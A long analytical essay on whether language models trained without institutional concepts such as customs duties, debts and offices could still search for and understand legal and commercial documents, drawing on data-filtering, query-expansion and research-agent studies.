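| The firm that declares the roller | The importer | That shipment |
| A percentage of the roller's price | A debt to the state | That import |

A materials model could represent the land and the roller. Almost everything else in the left-hand column is institutional. A price, for instance, presupposes a sale, in which ownership passes from one party to another for money.

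Institutional concepts depend on one another, so a reader who has none of them has no obvious place to start. Laws determine who belongs to the legislature that makes them. Courts protect ownership, and the state pays the judges out of taxes on what people own. A reader using a glossary would go from one entry to the next without finding a term that could be understood on its own. People presumably get around this by taking part in institutions, since a child has handed over coins and argued about whose toy it is long before reading a definition of property.

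A model that lacks just one of these concepts will misapply the others, in ways that depend on which one is missing. An office is a position that exists apart from whoever holds it. A model that understood debts but not offices might conclude that the laboratory owes the money to the officer personally, and that her retirement cancels the debt. If it understood offices but not laws, it might treat the rate as the officer's opinion and try to change her mind with data on the roller's purity.

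### Could training remove these concepts?

Even if a developer deleted statutes, contracts and business news from the training data, these concepts would remain in ordinary language. The sentence "The technician borrowed our spare roller and promised to return it by Friday" involves ownership, permission and a promise, but no filter for legal documents would catch it. Searle counts language itself as an institution. If he is right, every text a language model learns from is a product of at least one institution, although a model can use a language without any concept of what sustains it.

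Scientific writing contains patents, safety rules about who may operate a furnace, and notes on funding, as well as the suppliers, standards and prices in a materials handbook. The acknowledgements in *Deep Ignorance* mention a fellowship that partly supported one researcher and computer chips that a company donated. A model could learn from many such notes that organisations own things and can give them away. Developers of vintage language models, who use only text written before a chosen date, have a similar problem with later information leaking into the training data.

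Models can learn a lot from scraps like these. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from occasional phrases quoted in English documents. In their own experiments, they tried to keep medicine out of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters by filtering out either whole documents or individual tokens (words and parts of words). They then estimated how much computing power it would take to train an unfiltered model to predict medical text equally well. For their largest models, filtering documents made training about 30 times less efficient in medicine, while filtering tokens made it more than 7,000 times less efficient. This suggests that models learn a lot of medicine from passages in documents about other subjects.

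Token filtering would be harder to apply to institutional concepts than to medical ones. Rathi and Radford's classifier read the text on both sides of each word, because "virus" can belong to medicine or to computing. Words like "charge", "duty" and "bond" have technical meanings in a materials laboratory as well as legal ones, and "must", "may" and "belongs to" occur on almost every page. Rathi and Radford found that more aggressive filters made their models worse at everything, and a filter that removed all references to permission and possession would probably ruin the model's English.

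They also admit that tokens related to medical knowledge are, strictly speaking, the wrong target for their classifier, because some training data improve a model's medical ability without containing medical knowledge. A developer can remove the documents on a topic and still leave the concepts from which a model could rebuild knowledge of it. Someone who has never heard of customs duties but understands borders, debts and officials could probably invent the idea.

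Experiments on grammar separate these two kinds of removal. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied the unusual English construction in "a beautiful five days". They trained small models on 100 million words of text and tested whether the models preferred correct examples to four scrambled or incomplete versions. Guessing would score 6.25%. Models trained on the full text scored about 70%, and models trained without any of the 2,448 examples the researchers had found still scored 47%.

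Misra and Mahowald then also removed related constructions, such as "a few days is all we need", in which a plural phrase takes a singular verb. Without these, the models rated unseen examples of the original construction, such as "a beautiful five days", 36.5% less likely on average. Removing a similar amount of other text had a much smaller effect. In the customs example, the tariff corresponds to the original construction, and everyday talk of owing and permitting corresponds to the related ones. If only the tariff were removed, a model might still have a fair chance of working out what a duty is from the everyday talk.

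*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) shows how a model might handle a kind of sentence missing from its training data. Researchers remove every sentence whose subject contains a prepositional phrase, like "the rollers in the furnace are hot", and test whether the model still picks the right verb form. The model could do so by combining two facts learned from the remaining sentences, that verbs agree with the main noun of the subject and that "rollers" is the main noun of "the rollers in the furnace" when that phrase is the object.

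The evidence is mixed, though. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of these studies and describes a negative result by Oba and colleagues, who put invented words into the training text. The models learned how to use a word when they saw it in the relevant construction, but not when they had to infer its use from indirect evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues ask whether the positive results reflect real generalisation or leftover word patterns that keep scores modestly above chance. In any case, getting from "a few days" to "a beautiful five days" is a much smaller step than getting from the concept of a broken promise to that of a customs debt.

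*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether a model could infer censored knowledge about the world, rather than grammar, from hints scattered across its training documents. In one task, the model worked out that an unknown city was Paris and used this to answer other questions. The method was unreliable, especially for smaller models learning complex structures. The model had also presumably heard of Paris, so it was identifying something familiar. Forming the concept of a city from the same hints would have been harder.

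Sindlinger and colleagues say that filtering can isolate a property only if a filter can recognise it and particular training examples carry it. If a model composes the property from other things it has learned, they say, removing examples can't fully isolate it. A tariff rate meets both conditions. Ownership seems to fail both, because it appears in almost every kind of text and a model could assemble it from many smaller regularities. Filtering could therefore probably remove most facts about institutions and much of the technical vocabulary, but would only weaken the concepts.

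### Telling an absent concept from an unfamiliar word

Filtering is unlikely to remove the concepts completely, so developers would need to test which ones a model still has. Mancoridis and colleagues found that asking for a definition is a poor test. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and the models were right 94.2% of the time. When the models had defined a concept correctly, they still failed about 40% of the tasks that involved producing or editing an example of it. They also misclassified more than a quarter of the examples they were given, compared with the half they would have got wrong by guessing.

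These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but the reason the test failed still applies. A correct definition is good evidence that a person understands a concept, because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways that exam questions can detect. A language model may misunderstand a concept in a way that no person would. This is a bigger worry with a domain-restricted model, since its training would be unlike any person's education.

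Paraphrase is the most direct way to test whether a model lacks only the word for a concept. A tester replaces "consignee" with "the firm that receives the goods" and sees whether the answers improve. Paraphrase works less well for liability. "Who has to pay for the loss?" relies on the legal sense of "has to", and a materials model may have learned only the physical sense, as in "a hot roller has to expand". A longer paraphrase might explain the concept well enough for the model to learn it during the test, so a correct answer would not show that the model already had the concept.

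A tester can also ask the model who is liable in new cases, such as when a carrier drops one roller, an earthquake breaks another, and a third cracks after the buyer has agreed to bear the risk. The cases have to separate legal responsibility from physical cause, or a model that always blames whoever last touched the roller will do well. Multiple-choice questions also allow shortcuts. On the four-option biology test in *Deep Ignorance*, always choosing the longest answer gave a score of 46%. *Deep Ignorance* therefore also used a version that excluded the questions three other models had answered correctly from the options alone.

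Asking about consequences makes it harder for a model to succeed by matching surface features. For example, a tester could tell the model that the laboratory owes duty on the roller, then ask what happens if the manager who signed the form resigns. The correct answer is that the laboratory still owes the money. A model could get this right by always answering that nothing changes, so the test also needs events that end the debt, such as payment. The test can also underestimate a model that understands debts but loses track of a long chain of events.

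Misuse is tricky to test for. A model should give a low probability to "the roller is liable because it is heavy", but one that has rarely seen the word "liable" will give a low probability to every sentence that contains it. Misra and Mahowald had a similar problem with rare words and corrected each score for how common the words were. A tester could do the same with pairs such as "the importer owes the state a duty" and "the duty owes the state an importer". Even then, a model could choose correctly because it has learned that duties do not owe things, without knowing what owing involves. A model may also make a mistake that it can recognise. In an example from Mancoridis and colleagues, GPT-4o explained a rhyme scheme, failed to follow it, and then recognised that its own words did not rhyme.

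Rathi and Radford's work on filtered models gives another reason to use closely related cases. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. The classifiers could tell medical from non-medical text nearly as well as classifiers trained on an ordinary model, but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suspect that the filtered models were separating what they had seen in training from what they had not. A domain-restricted model might likewise recognise legal text because it is unfamiliar, yet be unable to tell a permit from an invoice.

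Each of these tests needs a control, a second model of the same design trained on the full data. If the control also fails, the question may be too hard for a model of that size. The best evidence that a concept is missing would be that the model fails all four tests even when they are worded plainly, while the control passes. None of the tests would measure the practical skill of finding the right official. Measuring that would take something like a simulated office where some staff give unhelpful answers.

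The results will probably differ from one concept to another. A model might handle a debt between two people correctly but make mistakes when the creditor is a customs office. The tester would then know that the model has some concept of debt and that its difficulty is with the concept of an office.

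## Knowing what to search for

A tester can check whether a model understands debt by asking about debts, but in ordinary use nobody tells the model which concepts are relevant. If the laboratory asks its model to get a furnace roller delivered by a certain date, for example, the model has to work out that customs rules matter before any customs document can help.

### Meno's paradox

In Plato's *Meno*, Meno asks Socrates how he can look for the definition of virtue when he does not know at all what virtue is, and how he would recognise the definition if he found it. Socrates turns this into a dilemma, which Haslanger quotes in *Meno and the Paradox of Inquiry*: people cannot search for what they know, because they already know it, or for what they do not know, because they do not know what to look for.

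The usual reply is that a person can know a question without knowing its answer. A clerk who has never imported a ceramic roller still knows that there is probably a duty on it, that the duty is an amount of money and that the government publishes the rate. That is enough to start a search and recognise the answer. Even a vague but true belief that something at the border might hold up the parcel could be enough.

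This reply explains how inquiry is possible by assuming that the searcher already knows something, so it does not help a searcher who knows nothing. Plato's own solution was that the soul has the knowledge from before birth and that learning is recollection. Few people today accept this as a theory of human learning, but it describes an ordinary language model fairly well. Such a model's training data mentioned customs duties many times, so it may need only a reminder. The developers of a domain-restricted model have tried to remove the knowledge it would recollect.

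Information scientists met a similar problem in libraries. Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982), in *ASK for Information Retrieval*, argued that a search begins with an "anomalous state of knowledge". People recognise that their knowledge of a topic or situation is inadequate, but they usually can't specify what would fix it. Designers of search systems at the time assumed that people could. Most systems returned the documents whose wording was most like that of the request, which Belkin and colleagues call the best-match principle. BM25, in which "BM" stands for "best matching", still works this way.

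Belkin and colleagues objected that best-match search treats a request as a description of the ideal document. A document is a coherent statement of what its author knows, and the person making the request lacks that knowledge. Of the 35 people in their design study, only two had needs that seemed suited to best-match search. Belkin and colleagues wanted systems that would let people describe the problem they were trying to solve and interact with them as their view of it changed. An AI agent comes close to this, since the laboratory manager describes a problem and the agent writes the queries.

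But their theory starts after someone has recognised an anomaly, and a materials model may not detect any gap in its delivery plan.

### Noticing an institution and wording a query

The model therefore has to notice that an institution bears on the task, which is the recognition part of Cohen and Levinthal's definition of absorptive capacity, and then word a query that retrieves the right document. An engineer can detect a badly worded query from the irrelevant results in the log, but if the model never notices the institution, the log contains no failed search.

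Nearly all the experiments are about wording. Researchers who build a benchmark start from a question, and the question already names its subject.

Choosing the right words is hard even for people who know exactly what they want. In *The vocabulary problem in human-system communication* (1987), George Furnas and colleagues reported that people spontaneously chose a surprisingly large variety of words for the same objects in five areas of computer use. In a passage that the blogger Patrick Durusau quotes, they add that no single word, however well chosen, covers more than a small share of people's attempts. They proposed giving each object many names, which could raise success rates three- to fivefold in simulations and experiments.

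People who draft laws usually use one term for each thing, since a second term might suggest a second meaning. Suppose a tenant searches for "landlord won't give my money back" and the statute refers to the return of a security deposit. BM25 matches only shared words, so it would give the statute a low score. The tenant knows that the money belongs to them, that the landlord needs a reason to keep it and that some law probably covers the dispute. They lack only the statute's vocabulary, so an alias linking their words to the statute's term would be enough. A domain-restricted model might not have the concept of money that one person holds but another owns, so evidence about lay people searching legal texts would only partly apply to it.

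People also adapt their questions to the system. *Investigating the Anomalous States of Knowledge Hypothesis in a Real-Life Problem Situation* (2005) summarises Robert Taylor's theory, in which the last form of an information need is a "compromised" query. The searcher rewords the need because they think a librarian or a computer could not deal with it otherwise. An experienced customs clerk who wants to know whether the roller will be expensive to import knows to type "parts of electric furnaces". A model that had never seen a customs document would have to guess how such documents are worded.

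People who are new to a subject often lack its terminology. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, asked three junior researchers to use an AI research agent for their own work over two weeks and to reword any question that it did not answer satisfactorily. In 176 cases the final question contained information that the initial one lacked, and in 37% of those the researcher had added technical terms or the names of specific things. The sample is tiny and includes only questions that failed at first, so it does not show how often missing terms cause a failure. The participants did repair their own queries, but they could tell that the first answer was not what they wanted.

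### When a model expands its own query

Query expansion is a common way to deal with poor wording. It adds terms or invented passages to a query so that it matches more relevant documents. To find the duty on a roller, a language model might write a few sentences in the style of a tariff guide, with a made-up rate. The search software then looks for real documents that resemble those sentences, which look more like a document than a question does. The rate can be wrong as long as the surrounding words are the sort that a tariff guide contains.

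Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*, tested how much query expansion depends on what the model already knows. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B expand queries in three ways, by listing related keywords, by writing a passage that answers the question, and by rewriting the question. They then searched with BM25 and two embedding models, Contriever and E5.

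Abe and colleagues took their questions from four datasets. Natural Questions and TriviaQA mostly have answers a few words long. MS MARCO consists of web searches, some of which need a longer answer, and BioASQ covers biomedicine. They tested a model's knowledge by asking it each question directly. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, they counted the model as having the knowledge only if its response matched the reference answer exactly. On the other two, they had GPT-4 grade the response and accepted partly correct ones.

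They scored the searches mainly by NDCG@10, which measures how near the top of the first ten results the relevant documents are:

$$\text{NDCG@10} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{r_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the relevance of the document in position $i$, and $Z$ is the sum for the best possible order, so a perfect list scores 1. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100. If only one document is relevant, the search scores 100 when that document comes first, 50 when it comes third, 29 when it comes tenth and 0 when it is missing from the first ten.

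The table gives the change in NDCG@10 when Llama-3-8B expanded the queries. In each cell, the first number is for questions the model could not answer and the second is for questions it could.

| Questions and search method | Keywords | Invented passage | Rewritten question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, BM25 | +5.98 / +7.74 | +7.42 / +9.44 | +3.77 / +3.80 |
| MS MARCO, BM25 | −1.60 / +1.59 | −1.13 / +4.00 | +0.01 / +1.79 |
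| MS MARCO, Contriever | −8.63 / −4.38 | −14.10 / −8.24 | −7.13 / −3.39 |
| BioASQ, BM25 | +1.51 / +0.33 | +1.55 / +1.09 | +2.91 / +1.47 |
| BioASQ, Contriever | −7.48 / −0.65 | −10.02 / −1.89 | −5.67 / −0.40 |

On MS MARCO with BM25, invented passages improved the search by 4.00 points when the model knew the answer and worsened it by 1.13 points when it did not. Knowing the answer also helped in most of the other comparisons. With Contriever, expansion usually worsened the search on these two datasets whether or not the model knew the answer, but by less when it did.

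The two groups of questions also differ in how well BM25 scores on them without any expansion. It scored 27.24 on the MS MARCO questions that Llama-3-8B could not answer and only 20.05 on those it could. Perhaps a question with a rare name is hard to answer from memory but easy to match by keyword. A search that already works well has less to gain from expansion, so some of the difference in the table may have nothing to do with knowledge. The results for GPT-3.5 suggest that this isn't the whole explanation, because its two groups started closer together, at 24.76 and 22.01, and invented passages still lowered the first score by 0.55 and raised the second by 5.20.

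The main exception is BioASQ with BM25, where all three methods improved NDCG@10 more when the model lacked the answer. Abe and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge matters more in general subjects than in specialised ones. But with Contriever, the BioASQ results follow the usual pattern, with much larger improvements when the model knew the answer. The exception therefore seems to depend on keyword search as well as on the subject. A model that cannot answer a question about a disease may still produce the right medical vocabulary, which helps BM25 find relevant documents.

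Rewriting the question depended less on the model's knowledge than the other two methods did. On MS MARCO with BM25, it was the best of the three when the model lacked the answer, and it never made the average result worse. Abe and colleagues suggest that a model can paraphrase a question without knowing the answer, whereas an invented answer often contains a wrong name. In support of this, they found that when the model lacked the answer, keywords and passages did not improve the search on "what" and "who" questions, where answers tend to contain names, but still helped on "how" questions.

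Paraphrasing a question would help a domain-restricted model modestly. The model could turn "How long will the roller take to arrive?" into "ceramic roller delivery time", which is a better query for the same information, but no paraphrase of that question contains the word "customs".

### A missing answer and a missing concept

Abe and colleagues tested models that lacked the answer to a question, but such a model can still have every concept in the question. Llama-3-8B may lack the date a treaty took effect, but it has learned what treaties are, so its invented passage will probably contain words such as "ratified" and "signatories" that also occur in the right document. This may be why invented passages added 7.42 points on Natural Questions even when the model lacked the answer.

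A model without the concept of a customs duty would not supply customs terms for the search. Given the query "duty on ceramic furnace roller", it might write a passage saying that the roller is rated for continuous duty at 1,200 °C. Searching with that passage would tend to return maintenance manuals. The experiment therefore probably underestimates the harm a missing concept would do to search, but its results can't be used to calculate by how much.

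Other results from Abe and colleagues are relevant to words with more than one meaning, such as "duty". They used questions about names shared by several people, places or things to test whether expansion helped to find documents about each of them. Expansion tended to help with the most popular meaning, as measured by visits to Wikipedia pages, and to help less or do harm with rarer ones. With Contriever, invented passages lowered recall in the first hundred results from 72.84% to 47.32% on questions with at least four interpretations, and from 88.71% to 71.71% on questions with two or three. An ordinary model is likely to use the right meaning of "duty" in a question about imports. A materials model would use an engineering meaning, and expansion would add more engineering words to a query that already had too many.

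Even when expansion succeeds, it may do so because of what models have memorised. Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, studied this in fact-checking, where a system has to find evidence for or against a claim. They had seven language models write passages to expand each claim in three benchmarks, drawn from Wikipedia, scientific abstracts and the web. Another model then checked whether any sentence in a passage followed from the benchmark's official evidence. At least one sentence did for between 27.6% and 83.5% of the claims, depending on the model, benchmark and method.

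For GPT-4o-mini on the Wikipedia benchmark, BM25 alone found 31% of the evidence in its first five results, and expansion raised this to 36.4%. The figure was 40.5% when the passage contained a sentence that followed from the evidence, and 23.8%, lower than for BM25 alone, when it did not. The other models and benchmarks mostly showed the same pattern. Yoon and colleagues suspect that the models had seen the evidence in training and were reproducing it, in which case expansion would be of little use for niche or new information.

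The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the figure of 31% covers all the claims. Claims for which a model wrote a bad passage may have been harder to search for, with or without expansion. A sentence can also follow from the evidence without coming from memory, and Yoon and colleagues do not claim to have shown that memorisation causes the gain. Still, their results and those of Abe and colleagues both suggest that expansion works better when the model already has much of the information it is searching for, which a domain-restricted model rarely would for a statute.

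### Agents that start from a vague request

The experiments on expansion involve a single search. Agents can search many times, so they have more chances to recover from a bad start. Wen and colleagues tested this by replacing technical terms in questions from three research benchmarks with generic words, then giving both versions to three agents. A separate model graded each answer by how well it met the needs of the original question.

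On the ResearchQA benchmark, the agent DR Tulu averaged 0.791 on the original questions and 0.565 on questions whose technical terms had been replaced. GPT-5.4 with search tools averaged 0.610 and 0.449. The two sets of questions differ somewhat because only some of the originals contained terms to replace, but paired comparisons confirmed that scores fell. The drop was smaller on ScholarQA-Bench and not statistically significant for two of the three agents.

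Some of the loss was unavoidable. In one question, Wen and colleagues replaced *Duddingtonia flagrans*, a species that traps small worms, with "a fungus". DR Tulu then discussed other fungi, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. No reader could have known which species the question was about, because the change had removed information as well as vocabulary. By contrast, "the tax on goods that enter the country" completely describes a customs duty, and a system that can match meanings might do well with it.

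Another question was about treating zeolite with sodium hydroxide to purify biogas. When "a base" and "a mineral adsorbent" replaced the chemical names, DR Tulu's answer still discussed sodium hydroxide and zeolites, and its score rose from 0.594 to 0.844. Its training probably covered enough chemistry for it to fill in the likely chemicals. This is only one example, but the materials model would have the same advantage with chemistry but not with customs.

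When ResearchQA questions lacked their technical terms, the agents seldom showed any sign of recognising the gap. There was no such sign in 84.0% of DR Tulu's answers, 80.4% of GPT-5.4's and 92.9% of Tongyi-DeepResearch's. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 9.5% of cases, and the other two almost never did. The answers still looked sound, because in the agents whose citations Wen and colleagues could check, the share of citations that supported their claims did not fall significantly. The laboratory's manager could likewise receive an accurate, well-sourced report on transport times that leaves out customs.

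When the question was vaguer, the agents searched with more words that did not appear in the question, their earlier queries or the documents they had found, which suggests that they drew more on parametric knowledge. An ordinary agent may fill a gap in the question with a sensible guess about law or commerce, whereas a materials model would fill it with physics.

Even when a question is fully worded, choosing a search direction is a large part of the difficulty. In *Explore Before Committing*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified research agents' failures by the earliest unrecoverable mistake. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard questions for browsing agents, about 78% of failures came from the exploration stage, before the agent had found a reliable direction. On GAIA, where searches are more straightforward, about 6% did.

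On BrowseComp, the agents did best when they pursued specific candidates and also changed direction often. They succeeded 25% of the time when they pursued specific candidates but rarely changed direction, and 26% when they changed direction often but stuck to broad keywords. Zhou and colleagues therefore built a system in which a model proposes up to five hypotheses, searches on each one separately and then compares the evidence. On a small version of BrowseComp, this raised Qwen3.5-122B's accuracy from 46.7% to 60.0%. Running the ordinary agent five times and taking a majority vote gave 56.7%, which suggests that extra attempts alone can produce much of the gain.

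A materials model might propose that the roller's delivery could fail because the ceramic cracks, the roller is too long for the aircraft, or damp gets into the packaging. It would investigate each possibility carefully. More hypotheses help only if one of them involves an institution, and a model without that concept has no obvious way to come up with one.

### Can search correct itself?

An agent can recover from a bad first query if the results contain the vocabulary for a better one. In the search for a musician that Chen and colleagues describe, the agent learned from its early queries that an unnamed award was a Grammy, and used this to narrow its later ones. But it already knew that it was looking for an award, so it could tell which part of a document mattered.

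The agents in Wen and colleagues' study were less successful at picking up vocabulary, despite their wide general knowledge. When the questions lacked technical terms, DR Tulu and Tongyi-DeepResearch retrieved more documents they had not seen before, but they did not take a correspondingly larger share of their new search terms from those documents. With the vaguest version of the questions, that share fell significantly for both agents.

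One failed search can also lead to more. Chen and colleagues tested a version of their system that gave the search software the agent's recent reasoning, queries and retrieved documents along with the new query. In 11.45% of runs, the agent never found a document with relevant evidence. Those runs averaged 37.46 searches, compared with 27.18 overall. Chen and colleagues attribute these failures to irrelevant documents that were included in later searches and led to more irrelevant results.

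Embeddings can also help when the searcher doesn't know the right term, because they can match a description to a term that it does not contain. In Chen and colleagues' tests with Tongyi-DeepResearch, a conventional embedding model gave an accuracy of 48.67%, well above BM25's. A query such as "what could stop a parcel at the border" might well bring up a page on customs clearance. But the query still has to be about the right subject. "Flight time from Frankfurt to Chicago" is close in meaning to other texts about flights, so it would probably not bring up the customs page.

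Search software may be able to help a searcher who doesn't know exactly what to search for if it can see more than the query. Chen and colleagues also gave it the agent's latest reasoning, which usually includes the purpose of the search. This raised Tongyi-DeepResearch's accuracy from 48.67% to 55.54% without further training of the embedding model, although another agent, GLM-4.7, barely improved. With an embedding model trained to use the reasoning, Tongyi-DeepResearch reached 66.27%.

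The materials model's reasoning might mention a manufacturer in Germany and a laboratory in Illinois, and an embedding network trained on ordinary text could place that reasoning close to documents about imports. A search would then return customs rules that the reasoning never mentioned, because the network has the institutional associations that the model lacks. The model would still have to run the search and recognize why an unexpected result is relevant.

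The simplest solution is for the user to name the institution. If the manager writes "and get it through customs", the model no longer has to infer that customs matters, only how to word the search. But managers are most likely to leave this out when it seems too obvious to mention, and it would be obvious to any employee who had ever ordered something from abroad.

### Searching for the roller's paperwork

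Suppose the model first searches for "air freight time ceramic roller". The archive contains a carrier's guide whose stated times, according to a footnote, exclude customs clearance. The model has no concept of customs, but it can work out that clearance is a step that takes time, which matters to the plan. So it searches for "customs clearance time" and finds the broker's terms, which mention duties, entries and classification.

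The next query, "customs classification ceramic roller electric furnace", combines words for the object with words for the institution. BM25 now scores the ruling highly, because customs officials describe goods in detail when they classify them. The ruling contains a tariff code, and a search for the code brings up the right line of the schedule. After four queries the model has found three of the four documents it needs. The documents supplied the words it lacked, and at the start it only had to look into an unexplained delay.

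The materials model might even find the ruling by accident. A search for "thermal stress in ceramic furnace rollers" could return it alongside technical papers, since it contains several of the same words. But the model's knowledge of materials would probably lead it to discard the most useful result as a poor source on ceramics, because the ruling, unlike the papers, has no stress measurements.

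A slightly different wording could also end the search early. If the model keeps only one word from the broker's terms and searches for "duty ceramic furnace roller", it may get manuals on heavy-duty rollers, which look like good results to a materials model. It might then check that the roller is suitable for continuous duty and stop searching. An engineer who read the log would see the mistake at once, but nothing in the results would look wrong to the model.

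If the manufacturer quotes a price and promises delivery in six days, and the deadline is three weeks away, the model may not search at all. It places the order and first learns of a problem when the carrier writes that customs is holding the roller. The word "customs" lets the model begin the same chain of queries, but with less time to finish them.

Even a successful search can miss another institution. Suppose the manufacturer's government requires a licence to export some high-temperature ceramics. The American tariff schedule, form and ruling don't cover this because they concern imports, and the licensing rules refer to controlled goods and end users rather than to rollers. A clerk who knows that governments restrict trade might still ask whether anyone has to approve the sale, even without having heard of these rules. The materials model could find every American document on the list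 without ever searching for an approval requirement.

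## Understanding the documents that are found

Even if the laboratory's search puts the tariff schedule and the ruling in the model's context, the model can still get the duty on the furnace roller wrong. Reading involves several tasks, and some need far more background knowledge than others.

### Three levels of understanding

Extraction means finding an answer that is stated in the text. If a user asks which rate is in the first column for furnace parts, the model can match the words of the question to a line of the schedule and copy "Free". This doesn't require knowing what "Free" means in the schedule.

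Application means working out what follows from a rule in the text for a case the text does not mention. Suppose the ruling contains the rule that a part that fits only one kind of furnace belongs under that furnace's heading. The ruling is about somebody else's part, so the model has to decide whether the laboratory's roller also fits only one kind of furnace.

Writers also leave out whatever they expect every reader to know, and readers have to fill it in. For example, a line in a tariff schedule does not explain that somebody has to pay, that the money goes to the government, or that the percentage is a share of the price. The table gives an example of each level for both documents.

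| Level | Tariff schedule | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Which rates are on the line for furnace parts? | Which code did the official choose? |
| Application | A separate chapter adds 10% to most goods and lists exceptions. Does the roller pay it? | The official relied on the part fitting only one machine. What about a part that fits two? |
| Filling in | Who pays, and what happens if nobody does? | Does the decision still hold, and can another importer rely on it? |

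People have the same difficulty with unfamiliar subjects. Someone who has never watched cricket can learn from a match report that a batsman scored 41. If they also have the rule for winning, they can work out how many runs the other side still needs. But they can't tell whether the batsman's captain was pleased with 41, because the reporter assumed readers would know.

The levels do not always get harder in this order. A reader who easily fills in that a shop expects payment may still be unable to follow a rule with nine exceptions. Extraction can also depend on filling in, because a reader can simply copy the duty on a German roller from the schedule only if they know what its two columns are for.

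Mistakes in filling in background are also harder to notice than mistakes in copying. A user can check a copied rate against the page, but the page may not contradict a model's wrong assumption about the background, such as that "liquidated" means "melted".

### Reading about a subject missing from the training data

The experiment in *Deep Ignorance* is probably the closest existing test of a domain-restricted reader, although it removed documents about specialised biology rather than about institutions. Researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. The baseline learned from unfiltered data. For the others, a program searched the training documents for about 6,000 technical terms from dual-use biology, research that people could use to cause or prevent harm.

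The strong filter deleted every document with two or more of these terms. This removed 8.42% of documents from the main phase of training and 9.36% from a shorter final phase. A weaker filter worked the same way in the main phase. In the final phase, it passed the flagged documents to a second program that restored the harmless ones, so it removed only 4.96%.

To test reading, the researchers had another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. In the closed-book version, the models saw only the question and its four options, so guessing would score 25%. In the open-book version, they also saw the abstract. According to EleutherAI's summary of *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract and close to the baseline with it. They did not quite match the baseline, perhaps because a model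 does best when it can combine what it reads with what it already knows.

Comparing the versions with and without the abstract makes this good evidence about extraction. If the filtered models had still known much of the filtered-out biology, or if the options had given the answers away, the models would have done well without the abstract too. They were small and had no special training in following instructions, so a larger domain-restricted model would probably extract facts at least as well. In Cohen and Levinthal's formula, $g$ was clearly above zero for these abstracts.

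The researchers also tried circuit breaking, which is extra training that scrambles a model's internal processing when a chosen subject comes up. Filtered models with this training did much worse on the open-book questions, even though the answers were in the text they were given. So a model can fail the test if something interferes with its reading, but filtering the training data alone did not have that effect.

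It is less clear that the test measured anything beyond extraction. The researchers meant the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, but they asked Claude for a challenging "open-book PhD-level test" whose questions required deep understanding and solid background knowledge. If Claude followed those instructions, some questions may have required application or filling in, and the filtered models may have answered them correctly. But Claude also had to write questions whose answers were in the paper, and many of those would require only matching words. An average over all 1,000 questions cannot separate the two kinds.

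Readers can sometimes extract an answer from a sentence without understanding it. Given the invented sentence "The brask halved the fenning of the tolvers", anyone can use the grammar to answer "What halved the fenning of the tolvers?" But nobody could say whether the tolvers would be better off, because that depends on what fenning is. A model without any biological concepts might therefore still score fairly well on questions that only require extraction.

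The filtered models still had many biological concepts. The researchers used a language model to draw up their list of terms and told it to leave out common words, scientific words used in many fields, and words such as "pandemic" that had become familiar through COVID-19. The filtered models could still read ordinary text about illness, cells and inheritance. They also did about as well as the baseline on tests of general ability, which included high-school and college biology to check that harmless knowledge survived.

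So these models were more like a nurse reading a virology paper than like someone who does not know what an organism is. The corresponding model for institutions would have the concepts of laws, debts and officials but would not have been trained on any customs documents. *Deep Ignorance* gives good reason to expect that such a model could find a rate in the tariff schedule. A model without the concept of a debt is much less like anything the researchers tested.

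The reading conditions were also unusually easy. EleutherAI compares the open-book test to retrieval with perfect results, because each abstract contained the answer and no misleading or conflicting information. The laboratory's archive, by contrast, contains a schedule with thousands of lines and a ruling that a later ruling may have replaced. Extracting an answer from such a schedule is harder because the model has to find the right line among many similar ones, which depends largely on knowing what the lines are for.

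The researchers counted the open-book result as a failure of filtering, but they also saw a use for it. A company that keeps control of its model could give only trusted users access to a database of dual-use research. Developers of a domain-restricted model could control its library of institutional documents in the same way, but they would have to assume that the model could extract any fact in the library.

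### Statutes and legal systems that nobody has seen

Ordinary models are trained on a great deal of real law, so a correct answer about a real statute may come from memory. Researchers have therefore invented rules to test whether models can apply them.

In *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) first tested GPT-3 on SARA, a set of questions about United States statutes. The best version of GPT-3 beat earlier systems but made several types of clear error. GPT-3 had learned the real statutes imperfectly, so it may have answered from memory instead of from the text. The researchers then wrote simple synthetic statutes, and GPT-3 did poorly even on straightforward questions about them. GPT-3 could not have seen these statutes before, so faulty memories of them cannot explain the errors.

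GPT-3 is long out of date, so its scores are mainly of historical interest. But the complication points to an advantage for a domain-restricted model, which has no imperfectly learned statutes to confuse with the ones in its context. An ordinary model may have to disregard what it learned in training when a tariff changes.

Synthetic statutes prevent a model from relying on knowledge of a particular law, but not necessarily from relying on the concept of law. One such statute might read, "A glorp that brims a tolver owes the warden two silvets, unless the tolver is dusk." If a glorp brims three tolvers and one is dusk, it owes four silvets. A materials model could work this out, since "unless" means the same in a laboratory protocol. But the statute also uses the word "owes", and a model without the concept of a debt could calculate the four silvets and still not understand that the glorp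 is obliged to pay them.

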